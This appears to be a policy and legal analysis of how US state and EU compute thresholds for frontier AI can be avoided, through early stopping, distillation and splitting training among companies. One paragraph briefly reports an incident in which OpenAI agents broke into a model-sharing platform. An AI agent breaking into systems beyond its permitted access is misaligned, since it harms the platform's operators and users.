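The worry about fine-tuning was that a developer would train a model to just below the threshold, then add a second large stage and claim that each stage was below it separately. The state definitions already prevent this by adding the stages together, and they are stricter than the proposed 15% rule. For example, a model with 9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 1.2 × 10^25 of fine-tuning has a state total of 1.02 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. The 15% rule would leave out the fine-tuning because it is only 13% of the pre-training compute,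 so the model would stay below the threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos chose 15% as roughly the smallest addition that reliably improves a model, so that developers wouldn't have to track trivial fine-tuning. That made sense when fine-tuning mostly adjusted a model's style, but it looks too high for reasoning training, given what OpenAI probably achieved with less than 10%.

Reuse includes distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, and two methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, trained agents guide a new one. In one experiment, the new agent took about a tenth as many steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and then surpassed it. "Reincarnation" starts from a previously trained agent, and takes 10 to 15 times less compute to match it, or 2 to 5 times less to surpass it. Both results come from training agents on particular tasks, so the savings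 may not carry over to general-purpose language models.

Engineers can expand a model by training a small one, adding parameters and continuing training. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. In one set of experiments, expanded models matched the performance of ordinarily trained ones with about half the compute, though training the small starting model had taken only 1% of the total. If that saving held for frontier models, a developer could use 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model that would otherwise have needed 1.2 × 10^26.

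The proposed remedy is to halve the threshold for expanded models. However, a better way of filtering data might save just as much compute, and the lower threshold would not apply to models trained that way. Regulators would need a list of techniques, each with its own lower threshold, and the list would be out of date almost as soon as they published it.

Adding inference compute, the compute a model uses when answering requests, is the technique furthest from the statutes' wording. A developer can have a model produce many answers to a question and select the best, or reason for longer. General capabilities stop improving after a while, but mathematics and coding continue to improve further. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that in those two areas, using 100,000 to a million times more compute per request can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

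Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the excess inference compute into training compute and add it to the model's total. In their worked example, they describe a rise from 10^11 to 10^15 operations as three orders of magnitude, though it is four. Their method would be awkward to administer because customers may set the amount of compute per answer long after training. The same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, and its developer could not know in advance whether the law applied. Cost limits the technique somewhat, since the developer trains a model once but pays for extra inference with every answer. Pistillo and Villalobos accept both problems, and think this route may turn out to matter less than they feared.

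### Which models fall on which side

Few developers publish their training compute, so most figures are outside estimates. The most detailed list comes from Epoch AI, which had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 operations by about mid-2025. The table shows a selection of these models and one model below 10^25. It also includes Grok 4, taken from a later summary in which Epoch AI describes it as the largest known training run.

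| Model | Estimated operations | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Approximate |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative; range 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 | High, but made during training |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Low |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low |
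| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | Known |

When a developer gives too few details, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, if the estimate is 9 × 10^25, the true figure could be anywhere from about 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a developer has stopped just short of the state threshold. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies should publish how much compute they use.

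Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence about 2026 models, but which of them are above 10^26 is still mostly guesswork. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below it, and notes that the company's wording allows for Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 to be above it. Anthropic had expected to need more compute. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, said the company told him in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future ones would be much bigger, in a note that the software developer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog.

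Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated trends in investment and in the number of models to project about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. If other developers have become as economical with compute as Anthropic, the low scenario seems more likely.

Models trained below the state threshold can evidently be very good. GPT-5 is probably one of them, since it used less compute than GPT-4.5. It scores 150 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's frontier scores on the index were 126 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), an 8-point gap is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 took several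 times 10^26 operations, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

The strongest models that some evidence places below the European line of 10^25 operations are small reasoning models. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below the line because of their size. None of DeepSeek's models is among the 33 either. Its R1-Zero scored 10% on AIME 2024, a demanding mathematics competition for American high-school students, before reinforcement learning and 71% after it. Epoch AI reports that the reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and algorithms are improving quickly, so a developer could presumably train a much better model with 10^25 operations now.

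### What the last tenth of a run buys

Suppose a developer has planned a run of slightly more than 10^26 operations and considers stopping at 9 × 10^25. With chips that sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rent for two dollars an hour, the last tenth costs

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours ≈ $14 million

A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish 10^25 operations in about three days. Other published figures imply a lower cost. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 operations would cost $7 million, at a rental price they call rather optimistic. Pistillo and Villalobos put a 10^26 run at around $100 million, or about $10 million for 10^25 operations.

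To estimate what the money buys, take the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, from a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla. Loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15, so stopping early raises it by a factor of

(1 ÷ 0.9)^0.15 ≈ 1.016

or 1.6%. Pistillo and Villalobos regard 2% as the smallest change that one can reliably detect. Even 1.6% is probably too high, because the exponent describes only the part of the loss that more training can remove, and some loss remains however long training continues.

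A second estimate uses current trends. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year, and that the best score on the capabilities index has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At those rates, frontier compute grows from 9 × 10^25 to 10^26 in about 24 days, and the best score rises by 0.9 points in that time. Much of that rise comes from better algorithms, so the last tenth of the compute contributes at most roughly 0.9 points. This is less than the uncertainty in Claude Fable 5's score, which is about three points either way.

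To allow for a 30% error in its own compute estimate, a cautious developer would stop at about 7.7 × 10^25 operations. That saves about $32 million, raises the loss by about 4% and lowers the model's score by at most 2.3 index points. The developer could recover some of the lost performance by using more compute when the model runs. On one mathematics benchmark, Pistillo and Villalobos found that ten times as many attempts per question helped as much as five times the training compute. If that relationship also holds for small changes, 16% more attempts would make up for a tenth less training compute.

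Published estimates of compliance costs are scarce and rough. The blog Astral Codex Ten guesses that a set of safety tests would cost $25 million, scaling up from its estimates of the yearly budgets of two nonprofit evaluators, METR ($5 million) and Apollo Research ($15 million). It calls this tiny compared with the $25 billion to $75 billion it guesses GPT-6 will cost to train. For a $140 million training run, however, $25 million equals 18% of the training cost and is nearly twice the cost of the last tenth of the run.

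Stopping a training run just below the threshold saves money on chips as well as compliance. In return, the developer gives up the revenue that a slightly better model would have earned. If it chose the size of the run sensibly, the last few operations were worth little more than they cost, so almost any compliance cost could be enough to justify stopping early. The main exception is a close race, where even one index point might decide which model customers choose.

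The incentive also grows over time. Chip performance per dollar has been improving by 49% a year. At that rate, the cost of the last tenth would fall to about $9 million in a year. There is no particular reason to expect the cost of writing a safety framework and paying an auditor to fall as fast.

Still, complying with the state laws probably costs less than $25 million, because they largely let developers choose which tests to run. The leading laboratories were already testing their models before any of these laws existed.

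### What is left to gain

How much a developer benefits from staying below the threshold depends mostly on what else it has trained. A start-up with revenue below $500 million would take on only the lighter duties by crossing it, and avoiding those hardly justifies training a worse model. A large software company with no frontier model has far more reason to stay below, because its first run above 10^26 would immediately make it a large frontier developer with the full set of duties.

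An established laboratory has already incurred those costs. The state definitions cover a person who "has trained" a frontier model and set no date when that status ends. Under that wording, one past run is enough to keep a company covered, though no court or regulator has ruled on this. If such a company keeps its next model at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, it still needs its framework, disclosure statements and auditor for its models above the threshold. It avoids only the work specific to the new model, such as the transparency report and the risk assessment behind it.

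EU law reduces the saving further. A model trained with just under 10^26 operations is at almost ten times the EU's threshold of 10^25, so a developer that offers it in the EU has the systemic-risk duties anyway. Developers have a stronger incentive to stay just below the EU threshold. A 10^25 run costs about $14 million in chips, and the last tenth of the run accounts for only $1.4 million of that, so a $25 million testing programme would cost more than the training.

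A large laboratory does gain one benefit from keeping a single model below the threshold, because incidents involving that model fall outside the state reporting duties. According to IT之家, McCandlish gave the example of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. He said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation. That implies the model involved was below the threshold, although he acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, which McCandlish expects would bring in more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors'.

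## Distilling a small model from a larger one

A developer that wants a strong model with a low compute total can train a large model first and use it to teach a small one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from a group that represents the big AI companies, describes distillation as an efficient way to transfer skills from a large "teacher" to a smaller "student" with little loss of performance. Developers mostly do this because small models are faster and cheaper to run. But much of the compute behind the student's abilities was used to train the teacher.

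### How the student learns

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often has 100,000 or more. In ordinary training, the developer shows the model real text and adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss

−log q(x)

where q(x) is the probability the model gave to x, the token that actually came next.

In distillation, a trained teacher processes the same text, and the developer records the probability p(v) that it gives to each possible token v. (In practice the developer usually stores logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities.) The student's loss is then

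−Σ p(v) log q(v)

added up over the whole vocabulary. It is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Suppose the text is "The patient had a fever and a" and the next word is "cough". From ordinary training, the student learns only that "cough" was right this time. If the teacher gives 50% to "cough", 20% to "rash" and almost nothing to "bicycle", the student learns all of that from the same sentence.

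Companies that sell access to a model rarely reveal its full probabilities, so outsiders usually distil from the text it produces. They send the teacher questions, discard the answers that fail some check, and train the student to predict the remaining answers token by token. Epoch AI classifies this as synthetic data generation, which is closely related to distillation, but New York's former definition of distillation covered both.

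The student needs less training because it can learn from solutions the teacher has already found. A model that learns hard mathematics through reinforcement learning makes many failed attempts, but a student can train on only the teacher's successful ones.

### How close students get

DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. BERT was tiny by current standards, so newer results are more informative. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported fine-tuning other companies' open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its reasoning model R1. The table gives scores for R1 and two of the student models.

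| Test | R1 | Student with 32 billion parameters | Student with 7 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 94.3% | 92.8% |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | 79.8% | 72.6% | 55.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.5% | 62.1% | 49.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9% | 57.2% | 37.6% |

Both distilled models nearly match R1 on the easiest test, but the smaller one falls well behind on the others. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning instead of distillation, and that version reached only 47% on AIME 2024.

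These results show that distillation can pass on a skill with little compute, but they don't show that it reduces the total compute used in training. Judging by published parameter and token counts, pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for R1's base model and about 3.5 × 10^24 for the larger student's. Distillation would have added about 1.5 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the student's pre-training, if the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student trained on them twice.

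Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared the chip time each method used more directly, using a model with 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours and produced a score of 67.6% on AIME 2024. Distillation, in which the teacher scored text that the student generated, took 1,800 chip-hours and produced a score of 74.4%.

Student models tend to be good at a narrower range of tasks than the larger models they learn from. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission, describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters that improved from 45% to 68% on school mathematics problems after extra training on synthetic data, which took only about 2% of the original compute. But they think small models are still less flexible across subjects than large ones, and cite research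 suggesting that reasoning improves markedly on a wider range of tests above about 1.6 billion parameters.

### One student under three counting rules

Suppose a teacher model with 10^12 active parameters was trained on 5 × 10^13 tokens, using 3 × 10^26 operations. A student model with 3 × 10^10 parameters is trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^24 operations, about an eightieth of the teacher's total. Generating 10^12 of the student's tokens with the teacher took another 2 × 10^24 operations.

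| What counts | Total operations | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (states)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student's training | 3.6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Student's training and text generation | 5.6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Student's training, text generation and teacher's training | About 3.06 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Counting the compute used to generate text doesn't put this student above either threshold, though it could in other cases. If the developer kept only one generated token in four, generation would take 8 × 10^24 operations and the total would be 1.16 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. If the teacher instead supplied its probabilities for all 2 × 10^13 tokens, running the teacher would take 4 × 10^25 operations. The state threshold is much harder to reach this way, so the main question under the state laws is whether the teacher's own training counts.

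Erben and colleagues would count computation that directly updates the student or creates inputs tied to the student's current state. They would leave out text that a developer could reuse to train other models, as they would any standard dataset, so their total here is probably 3.6 × 10^24. But they would count a teacher's probabilities. The total would then depend on whether the student learned from the teacher's text or its probabilities, which seems hard to justify when either can transfer the same skill.

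Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count everything a developer spends upstream of the final model, including the teacher's training. They call leaving out the teacher's training the "distillation loophole". Their example is the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3, which excludes the cost of training R1, one of its teachers.

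Casper and colleagues make an exception for openly available resources. A developer that downloaded someone else's teacher for free would count the compute used to run it, but not to train it, for a total of 5.6 × 10^24. A developer could exploit this by releasing its own teacher just before distilling it, so they suggest still counting anything the developer itself released in, say, the previous six months. It's less clear how much of a closed teacher's training compute they would count for an outside developer that pays for the teacher's answers.

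Counting the teacher's training in full also gives strange results for small students. A spelling corrector that took 10^21 operations to train would have a total just above 3 × 10^26 if the same teacher had helped to train it. Regulators could divide the teacher's compute among its students, but then a laboratory could lower each student's total by training more students. With 30 students like the one in the table, each would be assigned 10^25 operations from the teacher's training, for a total of about 1.6 × 10^25, well below the state threshold.

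### Other compute that the totals miss

Distillation is one of several ways to improve a model using compute outside its own training run. According to Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, so pre-training compute was a reasonable proxy for capability. Developers now also use a lot of compute for synthetic data and reward models. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their system's gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

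A reward model can train a student model on another model's judgements without giving it any text to copy. Erben and colleagues describe how the research institute AllenAI trained its Tülu 405B model. Several models answered a set of prompts, and a strong model such as GPT-4o graded the answers. AllenAI then trained Tülu to prefer the better answer in each pair. Under Erben and colleagues' criteria, Tülu's total excludes almost all the compute used before that last step, and also the compute used to train the grading model.

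The omitted compute can exceed the counted compute. For AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that learned from its own games, generating a single move for training took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on it took about 10^11. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the moves depended on the model's state at the time. Denain and Wu, also writing for Epoch AI, add that companies train some models they never release.

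Tools can also make a model much more useful without extra training. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which connects the underlying model to other software. Epoch AI doubts that changing the thresholds would fix all these problems, because nobody knows how much each kind of compute contributes or how the kinds interact. Like Heim and Koessler, it would still use compute as a first filter alongside capability tests, but it also suggests regulating organisations or applications as an alternative. Its own public estimates count only pre-training and post-training compute, so a list of models based on them has the same gaps.

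### New York's distillation clause

New York is the only one of the three states known to have passed a rule aimed at distilled models. As first printed in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as either a model that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute, or any model that a developer made by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model. It defined distillation as any supervised learning technique that used a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

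The legislature passed a narrower version in June. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied the clause only if the student's compute cost more than $5 million. It counted only the compute used in "the final training run", priced at average cloud rates when training began.

At the rental price used earlier, the student in the worked example would cost

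3.6 × 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 9 × 10^9 chip-seconds = 2.5 million chip-hours ≈ $5.0 million

That is right at the limit, and a slightly smaller student would have been outside the clause. Generating the text would have cost another $2.8 million, but that cost probably wouldn't have counted because generation was not part of the final training run. The limit would also have loosened as computing got cheaper. If chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, $5 million would buy about 5.4 × 10^24 operations a year later.

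Few models would have met these conditions in 2025. In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi asked OpenAI's o3-pro to estimate how many existing models the clause covered. The estimate was probably none, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as a possible exception. o3-pro also estimated that about six companies besides the frontier laboratories would pass the $5 million mark by 2029. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, called the bill an "eviction notice" for the state's 9,000 AI start-ups, but Zvi replied that none of them would have had to do anything.

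Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the distillation clause was meant to keep a company like DeepSeek under the law. As worded, it would often have failed, because the law imposed duties only on a "large developer", which had to have spent over $100 million on training frontier models. An outsider whose only frontier model was a $6 million student would have spent 6% of that. The clause mainly affected laboratories that had already trained a large model, by extending their duties to its students. It also required the teacher itself to meet the compute test, so a student of a student could have escaped coverage.

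The 2025 Act also addressed distillation through the developer of the teacher model. A large developer's safety protocol had to describe tests of whether its model could help someone create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Those tests might have shown how much a determined distiller could extract, without the state having to find one.

The 2026 amendment removed both provisions, and Cooley lists the distillation clause among the deletions. Lapowsky reported in December 2025 that Governor Hochul had proposed replacing the whole Act with California's text, which would drop the clause. "They just let China off the hook," one source said. Hochul's spokesperson declined to discuss the details. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul described the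 agreed changes as "certain clarifications" and mentioned safety frameworks and incident reports. The ten findings that open the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) do not mention distillation.

The most likely explanation is that New York dropped the distillation clause because California's law had nothing like it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes a compromise that adopted much of California's wording but kept several New York provisions, though not the distillation clause.

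MultiState's conclusion that the final law does not cover distilled models is slightly too broad. A student whose own training took more than 10^26 operations is still a frontier model. A student that the developer made by removing parameters from a frontier model and training what was left probably is too, because the law adds the compute for modifications to that of the "preceding foundation model". If the student was trained from scratch, a court would probably be reluctant to count the teacher's training, because the legislature deleted the clause that covered such models. No court or regulator has ruled on any of these points.

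### Distilled models in the EU

The European Commission seems to have changed its position on teacher models. Casper and colleagues cite its 2025 draft guidelines as support for counting teacher models toward the total, but the final annex excludes the compute used to train "parent" models for distillation, without giving a reason. Under its rules on synthetic data, the student in the example has a total of 5.6 × 10^24 operations, or 3.6 × 10^24 if the text is publicly accessible.

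Both figures are below 10^25, so the Commission would not presume that the student poses systemic risk. The student is far above the 10^23 figure for general-purpose models, so its provider still has the ordinary duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training content. A student that matched the most advanced models would still be a systemic-risk model under the Act's capability test.

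The European Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Its rule treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. If a laboratory distils its own model, a broad reading of that rule would make the student a later stage of the teacher, with the teacher's 3 × 10^26 operations and all the duties that follow.

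A narrower reading seems better for a student with its own large pre-training run, because the Commission says such a run starts a model's lifecycle. The exclusion for parent models would also achieve little if every in-house student counted as the same model as its teacher. But if the student starts from some of the teacher's parameters, the annex expressly includes the compute used to train them. Neither the Commission nor a court has said which reading applies to a student trained from scratch.

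An outsider that trains a new student model is that model's provider. But if it only fine-tunes someone else's open model on a teacher's answers, as DeepSeek did, the Commission's one-third rule for modifications applies. On the estimate above, DeepSeek's fine-tuning took less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the open model. The kind of distillation that needs the least compute therefore normally creates no new provider.

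### In-house students and outsiders

Under the state laws, a laboratory that distils its own frontier model keeps its company-level duties because it trained the teacher. But a student trained with 3.6 × 10^24 operations is probably not a frontier model, so, like any other model below the threshold, it does not need transparency or incident reports.

This kind of distillation is common. For example, Epoch AI notes that Meta used its larger Behemoth model to help train the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models.

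A laboratory might also use the teacher only internally and sell only the students. In New York, a developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a frontier model available to third parties, so the laboratory would apparently never have to publish one. A large developer would still have to send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but a start-up below the revenue threshold would not. Unless a reportable incident occurred, the state and the public might learn very little about the model behind the start-up's products.

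An outsider that distils another company's model has no duties under the state laws unless it has also trained a frontier model. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reports that in February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both accused outsiders of distilling their models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. By September, three US security agencies were accusing six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web.

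The official response has focused on protecting the teacher model. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that four senators introduced in August, treats extraction by foreign adversaries as a national security threat. Stopping unauthorised copying could reduce the number of unregulated student models, but it wouldn't affect a laboratory that distils its own model or buys permission to distil someone else's.

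### Whether a law should cover students

The argument for a distillation clause is that if compute stands in for capability, a law should not ignore a method that gives a small model much of a large one's capability. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) made a similar point in its comments on California's draft policy report, listing distillation among the reasons why models below a threshold may come to merit inclusion. A student model with a narrower range of skills than the larger model can still be dangerous, since someone who wants help with one dangerous task could distil mainly that skill.

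Most students are probably harmless, though, and a clause without limits would cover the spelling corrector. New York tried to exclude such models with the $5 million floor and the requirement of similar capabilities. The similarity requirement is hard to apply. DeepSeek's larger student scored 73% on AIME 2024 against R1's 80%, which might count as similar, but its smaller one scored 56%. The bill did not specify which tests to use or how close the scores had to be. A developer also couldn't be sure before training a student whether the clause would cover it, so the clause lacked one of the main advantages of a compute threshold.

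Distillation is easy to prove when a laboratory distils its own model, because the laboratory has records of the teacher's outputs and employees who know what it did. It is very hard to prove when an outsider does it, because the outsider can spread its requests among many accounts, and the teacher's owner, who may be a competitor, holds the best evidence. Larger purchases are easier to detect. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the 10^12 tokens in the worked example would cost $10 million, which a seller ought to notice, while 800,000 answers averaging 5,000 tokens would cost $40,000. A developer may also train on a teacher's output without meaning to, because the web contains a great deal of text written by AI models.

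Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This would help regulators decide where to look, but a model developed with better data or algorithms would also perform unusually well for its compute.

A distillation clause is therefore much easier to justify for students that a company makes from its own models. The company already has a safety framework and can easily show how it made the student, so extending its duties to its most capable students would add fairly little work. New York's clause came close to this, perhaps by accident, because of the $100 million condition. For students made by outsiders, a rule based on what the student can do would avoid the need to prove where its training text came from.

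## Dividing one training effort among several companies

Distillation works by keeping a model's own total of operations low. Companies that divide a model's training may not need a low total, because a state law can cover the model without requiring anyone to report on it.

Suppose company A trains a general-purpose model with 7 × 10^25 operations, and company B takes A's parameters and continues the training with another 5 × 10^25. At the rental price used earlier, the chips cost A about $97 million and B about $69 million. The state laws add later modifications to the original run, so the finished model totals 1.2 × 10^26 operations and is very probably a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois. B might object that "the developer" in the counting rule means the company that did the original run, but the rule covers modifications to "a preceding foundation model" and doesn't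 require the developer to have trained that model.

The laws place their duties on frontier developers, though, and neither A nor B has itself used 10^26 operations.

### Whose computing power counts

In the California text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. This applies only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power for that model to meet "the technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model. The New York State Assembly used the same words in its amendment.

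On a narrow reading, "the person has used" is literal, and each company counts only the operations it used itself. A used 7 × 10^25 operations and B used 5 × 10^25, so neither is a frontier developer, and the frontier model has no legal developer. Nobody has to publish a transparency report or report a safety incident. California's whistleblower protections cover only employees of frontier developers, so they don't help anyone at A or B. This reading also sets no limit on the total compute that companies could combine. Ten companies that each contributed 9 × 10^25 operations could together train a model with 9 × 10^26, nearly twice the estimate for Grok 4, and all ten would be outside the law.

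On a broad reading, the "technical specifications" include the counting rule, which is in the same subdivision as the number. That rule adds the original run to the modifications, so B's total for this model is 1.2 × 10^26 and B is a frontier developer. A still isn't a frontier developer, because it neither used nor intended to use that much computing power.

Under the broad reading, everyone who trains a frontier model automatically meets the condition about computing power, so the condition appears redundant. The best answer is that it deals with timing, since the words "intends to use" cover a developer whose training run has only just begun.

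A practical argument supports the narrow reading, as does the literal wording. Suppose a dental software company downloads an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with 10^20. On the broad reading, the company has arguably trained a frontier model and must publish a transparency report when it releases the result. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the vetoed bill better known as SB 1047, avoided this problem by treating a company that fine-tuned a covered model as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. SB 53 has no such minimum. The narrow reading supplies one, but at a very high level, the full 10^26 operations.

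In California, the narrow reading seems more likely to prevail, because it fits the statute's wording and excludes companies that the legislature did not want to regulate.

The broad reading serves the law's purpose better in a case like A and B's. No court or regulator has ruled on which reading is correct. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill written shortly before it passed, repeats the phrase without explaining it, and the summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* omits it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists which companies to cover as one of the decisions California makes in implementing the law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, which would be a good opportunity to settle the question.

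The Illinois General Assembly instead defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model, or initiates its training, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". This wording ties the computing power to the training rather than to the person, so it is easier to call B and the dental company frontier developers in Illinois. Even A might be covered, because it initiated the training of what later became a frontier model, although A could reply that its own run never met the specifications.

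None of the three laws adds together the compute of related companies. Affiliates matter only for the revenue test, and the definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention them. Because the legislatures combined affiliates' revenue, a court would probably infer that they chose not to combine compute. High group revenue can't make up for a company's insufficient compute, since the revenue test applies only to frontier developers.

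### When several companies are one "person"

New York and Illinois could also reach A and B through their laws' definitions of "person", which include a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert". If A and B are such a group, the group has trained the model and used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier developer even on the narrow reading.

Neither statute defines "acting in concert", which ordinarily means acting together under a common plan. Evidence of such a plan would include a contract that A and B signed before A started training, or a joint decision about which data each would use. The more sensible test is whether the companies agreed on the training itself, because if any agreement were enough, every buyer would be acting in concert with its seller.

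Treating a group as the developer creates practical difficulties. A frontier developer must publish its transparency report on its own website, and a loose group may not have one. The laws don't specify which member has to file documents or pay a penalty. It's also unclear how the revenue test applies to a group. If A and B each had $300 million in revenue, the group arguably had $600 million and would be a large frontier developer, though neither company would be one alone.

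SB 53 does not define "person", and no general California definition seems to do the same work. The law is part of the Business and Professions Code, whose general provisions, in a 2009 copy on Justia, define words such as "county" and "oath" but do not appear to define "person". The definitions elsewhere are narrower in scope or in content:

| California provision | What "person" includes | Where it applies |
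| --- | --- | --- |
| Business and Professions Code § 17201 | Corporations, partnerships, associations and "other organizations of persons" | Its own chapter, on unfair competition |
| Civil Code § 14 | Corporations as well as natural persons | The Civil Code |
| Labor Code § 18 (2007 copy) | Associations, organisations, partnerships, business trusts, companies | The Labor Code |

Casemine's *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 17201* (1977), Public.Law's *Civil Code section 14* and Justia give the three texts. None of the texts mentions joint ventures or people acting in concert. Two companies that cooperate under a contract also don't obviously form an "organization".

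A regulator could still argue that the singular includes the plural under section 16 of the Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack's *California § 16* (1937) reproduces. "A person who has trained" a frontier model could then mean persons who have trained one, and the computing power that "the persons" have used would total 1.2 × 10^26. This reading is doubtful because such rules normally let a law apply to several people who each meet its conditions, and pooling the conduct of people who don't individually meet them is a larger step. The reading would also pool the work of strangers, because the plural by itself doesn't require a common plan.

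California legislators had better wording available in SB 1047, which defined "person" in almost exactly the terms that New York and Illinois later adopted, including a group acting in concert. A company could argue that legislators deliberately left this wording out of SB 53, since the committee analysis describes the bill as much narrower than its predecessor. But the analysis lists many of the changes that narrowed SB 53 itself without mentioning the meaning of "person", so the omission may have been an oversight.

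### Changing the relationship between the companies

Under the EU AI Act, the provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) apply this definition to several arrangements, and the table compares the results with the state laws. The state entries and some of the EU entries are inferences from the texts, and no court or regulator has confirmed them.

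| Arrangement | Frontier developer in California | Frontier developer in New York and Illinois | Provider in the EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B are sister companies with one parent | The parent, if it directs and pays for all the training; otherwise unclear | Probably the group | Usually whichever company releases the model under its own name |
| A and B set up a company that does all the training | The new company | The new company | Usually the new company |
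| A sells its model to B, which continues alone | B on the broad reading, otherwise nobody | The same in New York; probably B in Illinois | A for the original, B for its modified version |
| A publishes its model and B downloads it | As for a sale | As for a sale | As for a sale |
| A does all the training and sells the finished model to C | A | A | Usually A |

Sister companies are the most worrying case because they can divide the work so easily. Two independent companies would have to negotiate, and one would be handing its most valuable asset to a possible competitor. A parent with two subsidiaries has neither problem. But the plan may fail because of the word "used". Developers often rent their chips, and nobody thinks the cloud company is using them to train the model. Using computing power therefore seems to mean directing it and paying for it. A parent that plans the whole run, funds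 both subsidiaries and lends them its engineers has arguably used all 1.2 × 10^26 operations itself. The plan is more likely to work if the subsidiaries really do make their own decisions, but that makes dividing the work much less convenient.

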